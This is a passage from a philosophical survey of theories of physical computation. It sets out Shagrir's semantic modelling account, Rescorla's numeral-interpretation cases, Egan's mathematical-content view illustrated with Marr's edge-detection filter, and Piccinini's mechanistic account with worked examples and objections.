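Shagrir also holds in his book that a system can implement a function without having content, but that it computes only if its inputs and outputs represent things in some target domain, such as its physical surroundings. The relation between those things must also have the same mathematical form as the function.

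Suppose a physical process turns an input *x* into an output *y*, where *x* represents *X* and *y* represents *Y*. The process mirrors its target if it turns *x* into *y* exactly when *X* and *Y* stand in a certain relation. A system that both represents and mirrors its target is a model of it. Such a system computes if its process and the relation in the target share a formal structure, and the system implements that structure.

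His main example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. It receives neural signals for the velocity of the eye and produces signals for its position. If the eye turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second, its position changes by 10 degrees, and in general its change of position is the integral of its velocity over time:

position at time *t* = starting position + ∫ velocity d*t*.

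The network's output signals are likewise the integral of its input signals, so integration describes both the eye and the network. David Robinson and other neuroscientists call the network a neural integrator. Shagrir thinks it implements integration but represents properties of the eye rather than numbers.

In this case the network's internal states mirror the target, as well as its inputs and outputs. People can hold their eyes still for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, so the brain must keep a record of where the eyes are. Theorists have proposed that the network does this by settling into one of a continuous range of stable states, each standing for a different eye position. The distance between two states corresponds to the distance between the two eye positions. The system is imperfect, and in the dark the eyes drift, usually by less than a degree per second. Shagrir doesn't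 think every computing system needs an internal model of this sort, and requires only that the inputs and outputs mirror the target.

The account plausibly excludes some things that don't compute. A stomach or a hurricane doesn't represent anything, so it doesn't count as computing. An old-fashioned film projector handles representations, but reordering the frames, and so the scenes they show, wouldn't change how the projector works. A child's addition table might have a mechanism that links the squares marked 3 and 4 to a square marked 7. Shagrir denies that this mechanism implements addition, because repainting the 7 as an 8 would leave the mechanism unchanged.

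He also accepts that almost anything might compute if its states had suitable content. Some critics will find that too permissive, although it does not mean that everything already computes. He defends the account chiefly as a description of current work in cognitive neuroscience, where its examples are most convincing.

The modelling account implies that every computing system has content. The master argument is meant to show only that when a system has content, this content helps determine which computation it performs. Shagrir concedes that someone could accept the argument and still hold that systems without content compute too, but he challenges them to say which non-semantic facts determine what those systems compute.

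### Shagrir's replies to two objections

Some critics reject the choice between AND and OR. They hold that the three-voltage circuit has a more basic computational structure, such as its full table of low, medium and high voltages, and that this structure determines which computation the circuit performs, whatever its voltages represent.

Shagrir replies that this makes it too hard for two systems to perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do their job by implementing the same two-valued automaton, and a few of them turn out to respond to a third range of voltages, which plays no part in the job. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation. If the full table determined the computation, we would have to say that the unusual ones had been computing something else all along. A circuit that distinguished 0–1 volt from 1.5–3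 volts would likewise compute something different from an otherwise similar circuit that treated them alike. Analog systems have many more ways to divide up the values, so no two analog devices might ever perform the same computation.

Coelho Mollo accepts that circuits with two stable states always differ computationally from circuits with three, because those with three are more versatile. Dewhurst calls the general problem "a serious issue". He suggests that experts can identify the properties relevant to a particular explanation and compare the systems only on those. Shagrir answers that if the relevant property can be the AND function rather than the full table, the critics have accepted his second premise.

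He also points out that scientists use the less basic functions in their explanations. Marr used a mathematical operation on the image to explain how a visual system could detect edges, and Robinson used integration to explain eye-position signals. Scientists regard these as good computational explanations without first checking whether the neurons have some finer structure. This seems to me a strong reply, but it doesn't show that content selects the function. Shagrir says that the dispute about basic structure is not mainly about content.

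The other objection, from Piccinini, is that content isn't needed to determine what the circuit computes. He agrees that facts outside the circuit matter, but thinks its causal connections to nearby components, such as a motor, are enough.

Suppose a high output moves a robot arm, while low and medium outputs appear to leave it still. This seems to be a reason to group medium with low and call the circuit an AND gate. But Shagrir asks us to suppose that closer inspection shows no movement after a low output, a medium movement after a medium output, and a large one after a high output. We can now group medium movements with large ones or with none, the same choice we faced with the voltages. Looking further into the surroundings may not help. If large movements reach apples and medium ones don't, that might favour AND, but medium movements might turn out to reach small apples. Shagrir claims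 only that nobody has yet shown how a non-semantic account could solve this problem, not that none ever could.

A similar problem seems to arise for content. Suppose a low voltage stands for no fruit, a medium voltage for a small apple and a high voltage for a large apple. Medium and high both stand for apples, which is a reason to group them and call the function OR. But they also stand for apples of different sizes, which is a reason to keep all three voltages apart. To apply Shagrir's rule, we have to know which differences in content matter, and it isn't clear that we can work this out from the contents alone.

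His other reply is more tentative. It concerns a case where content and causal connections fit different functions. Low outputs stand for apples, while medium and high outputs stand for oranges. Only high outputs move the arm. If we want to explain how the system sorts fruit, the relevant function is OR, because it groups medium outputs with high ones, as the contents do. If we want to explain the arm's movement, the relevant function is AND. Shagrir argues that scientists use computations to explain tasks they describe in terms of content, such as detecting edges, and that in those cases they should choose the function that fits the content. He adds that if content and causal role always selected the same function, this might only show that causal role explains what content is, in which case content would still individuate the computation.

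I think this shows that content matters when we explain how a system sorts or detects things. It is less clear that content determines *the* computation the circuit performs, because Shagrir allows that AND may explain how the same device moves. Someone could reasonably conclude that the circuit performs both computations, and that we choose between them according to what we want to explain.

### Rescorla: computing with numbers

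Rescorla thinks that some computations depend on content and others do not. His clearest examples of the first kind are computations on numbers.

A machine works on numerals, and the same numeral can stand for different numbers. Rescorla (2007), in a paper on Church's thesis (roughly, the claim that the standard mathematical definition captures exactly the functions that are computable in the ordinary sense), considers a Turing machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. Textbooks match strokes with numbers in several ways:

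- If *n* strokes stand for *n*, the machine computes 2*n*.
- If *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, which gives zero a mark of its own, the input *n* consists of *n* + 1 strokes. The machine turns these into 2*n* + 2 strokes, which stand for 2*n* + 1.
- If *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* in the input but *n* strokes stand for *n* in the output, the machine computes 2*n* + 2.

Given the number 3, the machine therefore returns 6, 7 or 8, depending on the notation.

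We must limit which notations we allow. Otherwise a machine that merely copied its input would compute any function *f* we liked, if *n* strokes in its output stood for *f*(*n*). The natural restriction is to allow only computable notations. Rescorla argues that this restriction makes it circular to analyse computability on numbers in terms of what Turing machines can do.

Rescorla (2013) applies this kind of reasoning to physical machines in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation*. Structuralists such as Chalmers hold that a system implements a computation if its pattern of causes and effects matches the computation's formal structure. Rescorla objects that implementation sometimes also requires content, and that relations to a community can help determine whether a machine implements a given computation.

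A machine can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's algorithm. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left over. The last divisor is the answer. For 115 and 20, the first remainder is 15. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves 5, and dividing 15 by 5 leaves nothing, so the answer is 5.

A community that writes numbers in base 13 could use a physical duplicate of this machine. In base 13, the second digit from the right counts thirteens and the third counts 169s. When people type "115" and "20", the duplicate goes through the same physical steps as the original and prints "5".

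| | Base-10 community | Base-13 community |
|---|---|---|
| What "115" stands for | 115 | 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 |
| What "20" stands for | 20 | 2 × 13 = 26 |
| Greatest common divisor | 5 | 1 |
| What the machine prints | "5" | "5" |
| Is it correct? | yes | no |

The greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1, because 187 is 11 × 17 and 26 is 2 × 13. So the duplicate doesn't compute greatest common divisors for its users. It still computes a function on numbers, but a strange one that takes 187 and 26 to 5.

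Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, objects that the same program can work in both communities. The programming language Common Lisp has one setting for the base in which it reads numerals and another for the base in which it prints them. If both are set to 13, the program reads "115" and "20" as 187 and 26 and correctly finds their greatest common divisor. Rapaport adds that the two machines would then differ physically, because their settings would differ. He is right about such machines, but this doesn't seem to answer Rescorla, whose example requires the settings to be the same. A machine set to base 10 could still end up among people who use base 13, and it would give them wrong answers.

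A better structuralist reply is that both machines perform the same computation, since they manipulate numerals in exactly the same way, and that the second community misreads the results. Rescorla can agree that the machines share a computation on numerals. But he claims that there is also a computation on numbers, which only the first machine performs. Euclid's instructions are to divide one *number* by another, and the second machine doesn't do that with the numbers its users give it.

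Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, gives a general reason to take instructions at face value. He proposes that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. Whenever the system is in a given state and receives a given input, it must reliably move to the state that the model's instructions specify. These states needn't be abstract, and one of his examples is a model of a lift with four states: door open or closed, on the first or second floor. To implement this model, a system must have a door and be able to travel between two floors. If a model's states can be specified in terms of doors, there seems to be no reason they can't be specified in terms of numbers.

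Someone who thinks that computation doesn't depend on physical details will reply that the lift's computation is the pattern of its states, which a circuit on a desk could share. The lift example won't settle this disagreement about what to call a computation. But Rescorla is right that a program needs some interpretation before anyone can implement it, because the signs of a programming language express instructions only through the way programmers use them.

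Shagrir holds that the physical facts determine which automata a system implements and that content selects one of them, whereas Rescorla holds that content can help to determine what the system implements. The two tests can give different results, because Rescorla's machines don't differ in how we should group their physical states. Within each community, the numerals "115" and "20" stand for different numbers, so the rule about sameness and difference of content gives no reason to regroup the states.

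The content in Rescorla's example is mathematical, so his two machines, like the twin gates, are hard to reconcile with Egan's view that mathematical content is narrow.

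## Egan: computation with mathematical content only

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, agrees with Shagrir that we describe a computing system partly by assigning content to its states. But she thinks the theory should include only mathematical content, and that claims about what a state represents in the outside world belong to theorists' informal commentary, which she calls the gloss. Her fullest statement of this view is the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), based on her Jean Nicod lectures.

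The view grew out of a dispute with Burge, who thought that theories of vision such as David Marr's sort states partly by what they represent. In several papers, including "Must Psychology be Individualistic?" (1991) and "Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content" (1992), Egan argued instead that the theory's states depend only on what is inside the organism and, as the theory describes them, are not about anything. Lawrence Shapiro objected in "A Clearer Vision" (1997) that this might be true of Marr's algorithms but not of his account of what the visual system is doing, which is about the perceiver's surroundings. Egan's later papers answer this in part by including some facts about the surroundings in the theory, while still leaving out content about them.

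Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), takes a position between two others. Fodor and many other philosophers hold that cognitive science sorts mental states by their content, and that some natural relation, such as causation or evolutionary function, determines that content. Noam Chomsky holds that content has no place in the theory, and that "representation of a cube" is just a convenient label for an internal structure with a certain role. Egan thinks Chomsky is close to the truth about the theory, but she objects that his use of "representation" makes every intermediate state of an intelligent system a representation. She also objects that it can't connect the theory to the abilities the theory is meant to explain, which people describe in terms of content.

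### Edge detection on a row of numbers

Egan's main example comes from Marr's account of how the visual system begins to find edges. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, describes the first filtering of the image with the formula

∇²G * I(*x*, *y*).

Here I(*x*, *y*) is the light intensity at each point of the image. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and the star means that we slide these weights across the image and take a weighted sum at every point, which smooths out small fluctuations. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how quickly the rate of change is itself changing. (Egan usually describes the output more loosely, as the rate at which intensity changes.)

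We can do a simplified version by hand on a single row of numbers. To smooth the row, we replace each number with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Instead of the Laplacian, we take the second difference, which is the left neighbour, minus twice the number, plus the right neighbour. Suppose ten receptors lie across the boundary between a dark surface and a bright one, and their readings flicker slightly.

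| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| After smoothing | | 11 | 11 | 11 | 21 | 41 | 51 | 51 | 51 | |
| Second difference | | | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | | |

At position 5, for example, smoothing gives 3 + 5 + 13 = 21, and the second difference is 11 − 42 + 41 = 10. The bottom row changes from positive to negative once, between positions 5 and 6, where the dark surface meets the bright one. Marr calls such a point a zero-crossing. Without smoothing, the second differences would be −4, 4, −4, 44, −44, 4, −4 and 4. These change sign seven times, and six come from the flicker.

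A quicker way to get the bottom row is to add the intensities two places to the left and two places to the right, subtract twice the intensity in the middle, and divide by 4. At position 5 this gives (10 − 20 + 50) / 4 = 10, as before. A mechanism that worked this way would compute the same function by a different algorithm.

### What belongs to the theory

Egan's "theory proper" specifies the function, the algorithm, the structures that the algorithm works on, and how neurons realize all this. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment. In Marr's case, one such fact is that sharp changes in intensity that appear at several scales of smoothing usually have a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object or a change in lighting. This explains why computing the function helps an animal see. If light behaved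 differently, the same computation might be useless.

Her division applies to the row of receptors as follows:

| Statement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The mechanism computes the second difference of the smoothed inputs. | Theory (function) |
| It smooths first and then takes differences. | Theory (algorithm) |
| These cells fire faster when the output is higher. | Theory (physical realization) |
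| In normal light, sign changes usually occur where one surface ends and another begins. | Theory (ecological component) |
| The input at position 5 represents the number 10. | Theory (mathematical content) |
| The sign change represents an edge. | Gloss |
| The system has mistaken a shadow for an edge. | Gloss |

The statement about normal light describes a correlation, which need not be perfect. Saying that the sign change *represents* an edge adds a standard of accuracy, by which a sign change caused by a shadow is a mistake.

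Suppose a shadow falls across a plain wall and produces the intensities in the table. The mechanism gives the same outputs as before, which are the correct values of its function. According to Egan, the mechanism misrepresents the shadow as an edge only relative to the task of seeing what is where. She also allows for mathematical errors. If a damaged cell gave 3 at position 5 instead of 10, the mechanism would misrepresent the value of the function, whatever was on the wall.

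The gloss also helps scientists keep track of what is happening at each stage of a complicated process. It can stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet, as when a researcher calls an unknown structure an edge detector and goes looking for it. In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Egan suggested that neuroscientists use the term "representation" mainly because it lets them ask whether a state is accurate, which connects their causal findings to the successes and failures they set out to explain.

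Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed about 800 philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists, and found that the neuroscientists were very unwilling to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. This fits Egan's claim that neuroscientists' theories can do without content, but it is awkward for her explanation of why they talk about representation. In the same discussion, Egan said that neuroscientists don't care much about assessing accuracy. Machery replied that the respondents were comfortable with causal descriptions but ambivalent about representational ones, so they don't seem to treat representational descriptions as shorthand for causal ones.

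In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that treating a state as a representation requires any special relation between it and what it represents. She also denies that content is essential to a mental state, because a state of the same kind could have had different content or none. She still considers representations real, since their vehicles are brain states that cause behaviour. She compares them to genes, which are real even though biologists identify them by their power to produce proteins and set aside some of their chemical differences.

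### The same filter in an ear

The same arithmetic would work if the numbers measured loudness at ten neighbouring pitches instead of light. The sign change would then mark where a quiet band ends and a loud one begins. Egan argues that Marr's mechanism would compute the same function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. She thinks it plausible that each of the senses has such a mechanism. Since the computation would be the same in every case but the cognitive content would differ, she concludes that cognitive content doesn't individuate the computation.

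Her other example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for things. One step in the theory subtracts the hand's position from the target's, which gives the direction and distance the hand has to move. A sailor who knows how to get from the home port to both the ship and some buried treasure can find a course from the ship to the treasure by the same subtraction. The mathematical description puts the arm and the sailor in one class and lets scientists apply what they already know about vector subtraction to both.

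Egan extends the argument by imagining two physically identical mechanisms on different planets. Visua computes depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes, and its states vary with edges in the scene. Twin Visua is on a planet where light behaves differently, so its states vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. The two mechanisms compute the same functions in the same way. A textbook author who wanted a single description for both planets could say that they represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In Egan's story, the textbook sells badly because readers on Earth want to know how animals see edges, which it explains only in an appendix. She concludes that content serves the interests of a local audience.

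In the book she compares choosing between such contents to choosing a temperature scale. "Water" thoughts and "twater" thoughts can be two ways of picking out the same inner state, as 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers refer to one property, whereas water and twater are different substances. This objection seems to misread the analogy, in which the temperature corresponds to the state in the thinker's head, which the twins share, and the liquids are part of the scales used to describe that state.

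A more serious objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, accepts that an auditory system might compute the same function as Marr's filter, but thinks it is an open question whether its states would be of the same kind as visual ones. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. All three are the same kind of device if we sort them by mechanism, but not if we sort them by use.

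So the ear shows that we can classify mechanisms without mentioning what they represent. Egan's view also requires that computational scientists actually classify them this way. Her evidence is that Marr treated the mathematical description as theoretically important, which is good evidence about his filter, but other research may work differently. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* accepts Egan's tests for whether content belongs in a theory and argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition passes them, because it sorts representational states by their content.

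### The frog

A frog flicks its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves across its visual field, and such things are usually flies. Does the state inside the frog that triggers the tongue represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing?

Philosophers have tried to answer by finding a natural relation that determines content. One proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. But a fly causes the frog's state by way of a pattern on the retina, so the retinal pattern is also a cause. Another proposal is that a state represents whatever it has the evolutionary function of indicating, but its defenders have at various times given all three answers about the frog. A third is that internal states represent things with a similar structure, as a map represents a city, but a set of states may have the same structure as many different things.

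Egan thinks the question has no single right answer. To explain the frog's place in its ecological niche, we may say that the state represents a fly. "Food" is a better choice for explaining how the frog stays alive, and "small dark moving thing" is better for explaining how its visual system works. The choice affects what counts as an error. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". If it catches some other edible insect, it has made a mistake only if the state means "fly".

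Egan says that the facts rule out most interpretations of a system's states, and that we choose among the rest according to our explanatory interests. In her example, we could interpret the states as representing the Dow Jones index only if they tracked the stock market, which would require a causal connection or an extraordinary coincidence.

Orlandi finds this unpersuasive because, even if we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that our interests determine what they represent. Orlandi is right, and some further fact about the frog might determine what its neurons represent. But Egan can reply that nobody has found such a fact, and that scientists have explained frogs without it.

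### If content chooses the function

Egan's account requires the function a system computes to be a real feature of that system. Shagrir thinks his example of two robot arms threatens this requirement, because identical gates in the arms have to be described by different logical functions. If content about the outside world determines which function a gate computes, and that content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

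Egan answers in the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are causal. They concern how the voltages that reach the gate affect the arm, and we can describe them without saying what any voltage represents. These facts may support a gloss about what the voltages represent, but they decide the matter without it. Once we have specified what the gate does at each voltage, she says, its computational description is fully determinate.

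Egan is right that we could describe the wiring in causal terms. In one arm, pressure makes the sensors send a high voltage, and in the other a low one. But her last claim is hard to accept, because the gate gives the same output voltage for the same input voltages in both arms, and its complete voltage table fits both AND and OR. If the wiring decides between them, then what the gate computes depends on something outside it. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that Marr's filter would compute the same function wherever we put it.

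Egan could reply that AND and OR are two ways of writing down the same computation, as some defenders of non-semantic accounts do. But Shagrir points out that if the theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, it no longer includes the truth values, and mathematical content becomes a gloss as well.

Marr's filter is less exposed to this problem than a gate is. Suppose we take fast firing to stand for darkness instead of light, so that an input of *x* becomes 62 − *x*, and we also reverse the sign of every output. At position 5, the three intensities the filter uses become 52, 52 and 12, which give (52 − 104 + 12) / 4 = −10, the old output with its sign reversed. The filter therefore computes the same function under both readings, much as a self-dual circuit does. But we could still get a different function by reading the firing rates as logarithms, as slide rule users do with lengths.

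### Are numbers really content?

Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical content fails tests that philosophers usually apply to theories of content. These tests require that a state have determinate content and that some natural relation explain why it has that content. He also claims to have found an empirical case in which mathematical content can't play the explanatory role that Egan gives it.

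According to Shagrir, the book's answer to Facchin is that odd interpretations, such as the one with logarithms, explain nothing. Mathematical content is meant to characterize the causal organization behind an ability, and these interpretations don't help with that. Egan had already said in 2014 that it is hard to see what a natural relation to numbers could even mean. The number 10 doesn't cause anything to fire. She thinks computational theories succeed without such a relation.

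This answer makes mathematical content more like cognitive content. Egan puts cognitive content in the gloss partly because our explanatory interests help determine it, and she now appeals to explanatory usefulness to choose mathematical content too. She says that all attributions of content are pragmatic. But she can still say that the mathematical description must fit the system's causal organization, and is false if the physical states don't follow the pattern of the function.

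Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content counts as content. In the book, Egan compares it to measurement. When we say that an object has a mass of seven grams, we map its mass onto a number, but the object doesn't represent the number seven. If computation is like this, Orlandi sees little reason to describe the visual system as representing numbers. Egan comes close to agreeing in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, where she calls the representation of numbers a "trivial consequence" of saying that the system computes a function. If so, the function individuates the computation, and Egan is closer to the non-semantic accounts than the phrase "mathematical content" suggests.

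Rescorla has objected that the numbers depend on our units of measurement and that we learn nothing about the mind itself from them. Egan replies that this is like thinking that a device that adds must use base 10. The comparison isn't exact, because changing the units alters the numbers themselves and not just the numerals, as changing the base does. The change of units makes no difference in the edge example, since doubling every intensity doubles every output and leaves the function the same. But for a device that squares its input, doubling the input and output readings would give a different function.

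The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff doubts that brains compute such functions. In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that Marr's formula applies to a perfectly smooth image that extends forever, and that neurons cannot carry out an infinite sum. Kirchhoff thinks we should treat the formula as a useful model that isn't literally true of the brain, just as physicists use the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, without concluding that real gases have no such forces.

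Egan answers that the description is approximately true, and that laptops and calculators are noisy too, so by this standard nothing would compute. She asks what more computing a function could require than a causal organization that we can interpret as computing it. Kirchhoff replies that a system might be interpretable as computing a function without computing it. His point about infinite sums has some force against Marr's formula, but less against Egan's general view. The arithmetic on the ten receptors is finite, and an ordinary circuit could do it exactly.

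### Finding the vehicles

Other critics accept that vehicles are real but doubt that scientists can identify them without content. According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, researchers look for neural activity that varies with something they control or measure, such as a feature of an image. They take the activity to represent that feature, test the idea, and revise it. They may also revise their view of what the vehicle is, deciding, for example, that the timing of a cell's signals matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. If scientists use content to find the vehicles, Mace and Roskies argue, it is artificial to say that the vehicles belong to the theory and the content does not. They think Egan must be either a realist about both or a pragmatist about both. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, similarly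 argues that views like hers either misdescribe the science or turn out to be forms of realism or eliminativism.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes the experimental variable from the content. The orientation of a line on a screen is an objective feature, and its causal relation to a cell's firing is part of the theory. Content goes beyond this relation because it also depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Egan agrees that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to what they find. She adds that scientists want theories that also hold in environments where the content that guided the original research might not apply.

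Her defence works if the vehicles, once found, can be described by their causes and effects. Mace and Roskies allow that this might be possible for a finished theory, though they don't think it would justify ignoring how scientists arrive at that theory. Her defence would be harder to sustain if two experimental variables led researchers to group the same neural activity in two different ways. Egan could say both groupings are real, but she would then need something to determine which one the theory should use.

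Egan had earlier given a similar reply to William Bechtel, who discusses place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Bechtel says this research aims to find out what the cells represent. Egan says its achievement was to find out what makes them fire and how they affect the rat's behaviour, and that calling this representation adds nothing of theoretical importance.

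Egan gives a different reply to Rescorla on Bayesian theories of perception. These theories treat perception as a kind of statistical estimation, and Rescorla holds that they identify perceptual states by what those states estimate, such as the shape of an object. Egan answers that the theories don't yet specify the vehicles, the internal structures that do the estimating. Until they do, she argues, they aren't committed to representations in her sense, and we can't tell whether the content they assign is essential or a gloss. A more complete Bayesian theory could therefore count against her view.

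### Explaining something already described by its content

Egan says that her theory proper contains no cognitive content, but it explains abilities such as seeing an edge or knowing where a cup is. A commenter on Egan's précis argued that this undermines her division between the theory proper and the gloss. Calling part of a frog a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, since we could also describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. If our interests determine which correlations and mechanisms we study, the commenter said, then they affect the whole theory and not just the gloss.

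Egan agreed that scientists begin with a target described in terms of content, but denied that their explanation must use the same terms. She had already argued in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) that computational states individuated without content can help to explain states that do have content. Elsewhere she compared this with biochemistry, which explains life through molecular processes that are not alive.

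This seems right but incomplete. An explanation doesn't have to use the same vocabulary we use to describe the thing it explains, and choosing a topic because it interests us doesn't make our findings depend on our interests. But if someone asks whether the theory has explained how an animal sees edges, the answer has to mention seeing edges. Egan accepts this. In a passage from the book that Chirimuuta quotes in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, she says that the explanatory debt for notions such as representation and content belongs to common sense, not the theory. The theory takes on this debt but needs the gloss to show that it has been settled. So a scientist could leave out the gloss when describing what the mechanism computes, but not when claiming that the mechanism does its job.

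Chirimuuta also argues that if science describes only causes because of the kind of explanation it seeks, then the absence of meaning from its theories is no evidence that meaning is less real than causes. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* on the Brains Blog, Egan says we don't have to choose between the scientific picture and ordinary talk of meaning and belief. She objects to the philosophical assumption that a theory of our cognitive abilities must describe them in terms of content.

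## Piccinini: computation as the work of a mechanism

Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a theory of computation needs no content at all, not even the mathematical content that Egan keeps. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) treats computing systems as mechanisms, which we explain by saying what the parts are for and how they fit together, as biologists do for a heart or engineers for a refrigerator.

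Piccinini wants his account to agree with what computer scientists take for granted. It should count laptops and calculators as computing, but not planets, hurricanes or stomachs. It should also make what a system computes a matter of fact, and allow for computations that go wrong.

### An adder, condition by condition

One of his examples is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numerals. It works from right to left, as people do on paper, carrying a 1 whenever a column's total is too big for a single digit. Given 0101 and 0011, it returns 1000.

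This circuit is a mechanism because it has parts, such as gates and wires, and it can add because of what those parts do and how they fit together. We can also explain how a single gate works, but in terms of electric currents rather than simpler computations.

The parts also have teleological functions, meaning that they are for something. A gate may pass on carries and give off a little heat, but its function is to pass on carries. A battery and a fan have functions too, but these don't involve processing digits, so we can ignore them when we ask what the circuit computes.

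The vehicles are voltages. Piccinini calls them digits if they fall into a finite number of types, and if the mechanism responds the same way to voltages of the same type and can respond differently to voltages of different types. (He regards swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a mere change of notation.) A string is a sequence of digits. Here the wiring supplies the order, because the circuit sends each pair of digits to different gates. A wire that switches from low to high passes through voltages that aren't digits, and the circuit works only if the other parts ignore the wire until it has settled. We can find all this out without knowing that 0101 stands for five, and Piccinini says that "addition" here means an operation on strings of numerals.

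A rule connects the inputs, and sometimes the system's internal states, to the outputs. The circuit needn't represent the rule, but the rule has to cover every input, here all 256 pairs of numerals. Internal states matter for an adder that adds one pair of digits at a time. Given 0 and 1, it returns 0 if it has stored a carry from the previous pair, and 1 if it hasn't.

Finally, the computation is medium-independent. The rule depends only on certain differences within the vehicles, not on their other physical properties. One could therefore build the same adder from gears or magnets, if they had enough distinct states and could be organized in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers now use the word "medium-flexible" for this.

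In 2007 Piccinini's definition covered only strings of digits, so it left out analog computers, which work on continuous quantities. It included most artificial neural networks, because people usually read the activations of a network's input and output units only when these are close to certain standard values. Shagrir describes how Piccinini later widened the definition to cover any vehicle whose portions differ in ways the mechanism can respond to. By the time of his 2015 book, *Physical Computation*, Piccinini held that all neural networks compute, although some of their computations are not digital.

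### Why a stomach doesn't compute

A stomach meets the first two conditions because it is a mechanism whose parts have functions. The problem is the vehicles, since bites of food come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and scientists who study digestion sort food by whether its molecules are carbohydrates, fats or proteins rather than by the bite.

Even if we could sort bites into a few types, they wouldn't form a string, because their order hardly matters. If we give the adder 1010 instead of 0101, we usually get a different answer. But chewing and digestive fluids turn a meal into much the same mush whether someone eats the bread before or after the soup.

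The condition about rules doesn't exclude the stomach, since we could describe it as mapping meals to nutrients and waste. Medium independence gives a better reason to exclude it, because digestion consists of chemical changes to particular kinds of molecules, and a circuit that went through a similar pattern of voltages would not digest anything. Piccinini doesn't claim to have proved that digestion isn't computation, and leaves the question to the science of digestion.

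Other systems don't count as computing for other reasons. The solar system has no parts that are for anything. An automatic loom can follow a program, but it repeats the same operations whatever the properties of its inputs. A genuinely random generator produces strings of digits, but no rule specifies which digit comes next. Shagrir objects that such a generator does follow rules, the laws of nature, which specify that its outputs will be digits. Piccinini could reply that the rule has to specify which digits.

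### When the adder breaks

Suppose the wire that takes the carry from the adder's first column to its second snaps.

| | Column 4 | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First numeral | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second numeral | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry received, working adder | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Output, working adder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry received, broken adder | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
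| Output, broken adder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we read the numerals as numbers, the broken adder gives 6 as the sum of 5 and 3. As long as the total fits into four digits, its answer is 2 too small when both numbers are odd and correct otherwise.

This makes it hard to say why the broken adder's outputs count as mistakes. If a system computes whatever function its causes and effects fit, the broken adder is correctly computing a different function, which adds two numbers and subtracts 2 when both are odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem for both causal and semantic accounts of computation.

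Piccinini defines miscomputation as what happens when a system is computing a function *f* but produces an output other than the value of *f* for its input. His account allows for this because it includes functions in the sense of purposes. The adder is for adding even when it gives the wrong sum, just as a heart is for pumping even when it has stopped. Engineers spend much of their time preventing such errors, so a theory of computation that didn't allow for them would have a serious defect.

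Piccinini distinguishes miscomputing from misrepresenting. A device for alphabetizing letters miscomputes if it takes in XQB and returns QBX instead of BQX, whether or not the letters mean anything. A painting can misrepresent its subject without computing anything.

The alphabetizer is a good reason to think that a computational error doesn't require content. But Piccinini's account allows for error by appealing to functions, and a semantic theorist can appeal to them too. Shagrir points out that an account can be both mechanistic and semantic. A semantic theorist could say that the adder's states represent numbers, that its function is to add those numbers, and that it has failed to do so.

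### Three arguments against the semantic view

In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) argues that functional properties individuate computational states, and that existing arguments for the semantic view are defective. One of his main reasons comes from computability theory. Mathematicians define a letter as something that differs from the other letters and can join with them to form a string, so they can tell Turing machines apart and prove what each can do without giving the letters a meaning.

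Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, accepts that most Turing machines don't represent anything, but denies that this shows much about physical computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, so it doesn't *do* anything. Maley and Shagrir both hold that a physical system that implements a Turing machine computes only if it has representations. Maley adds that computing was a human activity before it was a mechanical one, and that a person who systematically rearranged meaningless symbols would not have been computing.

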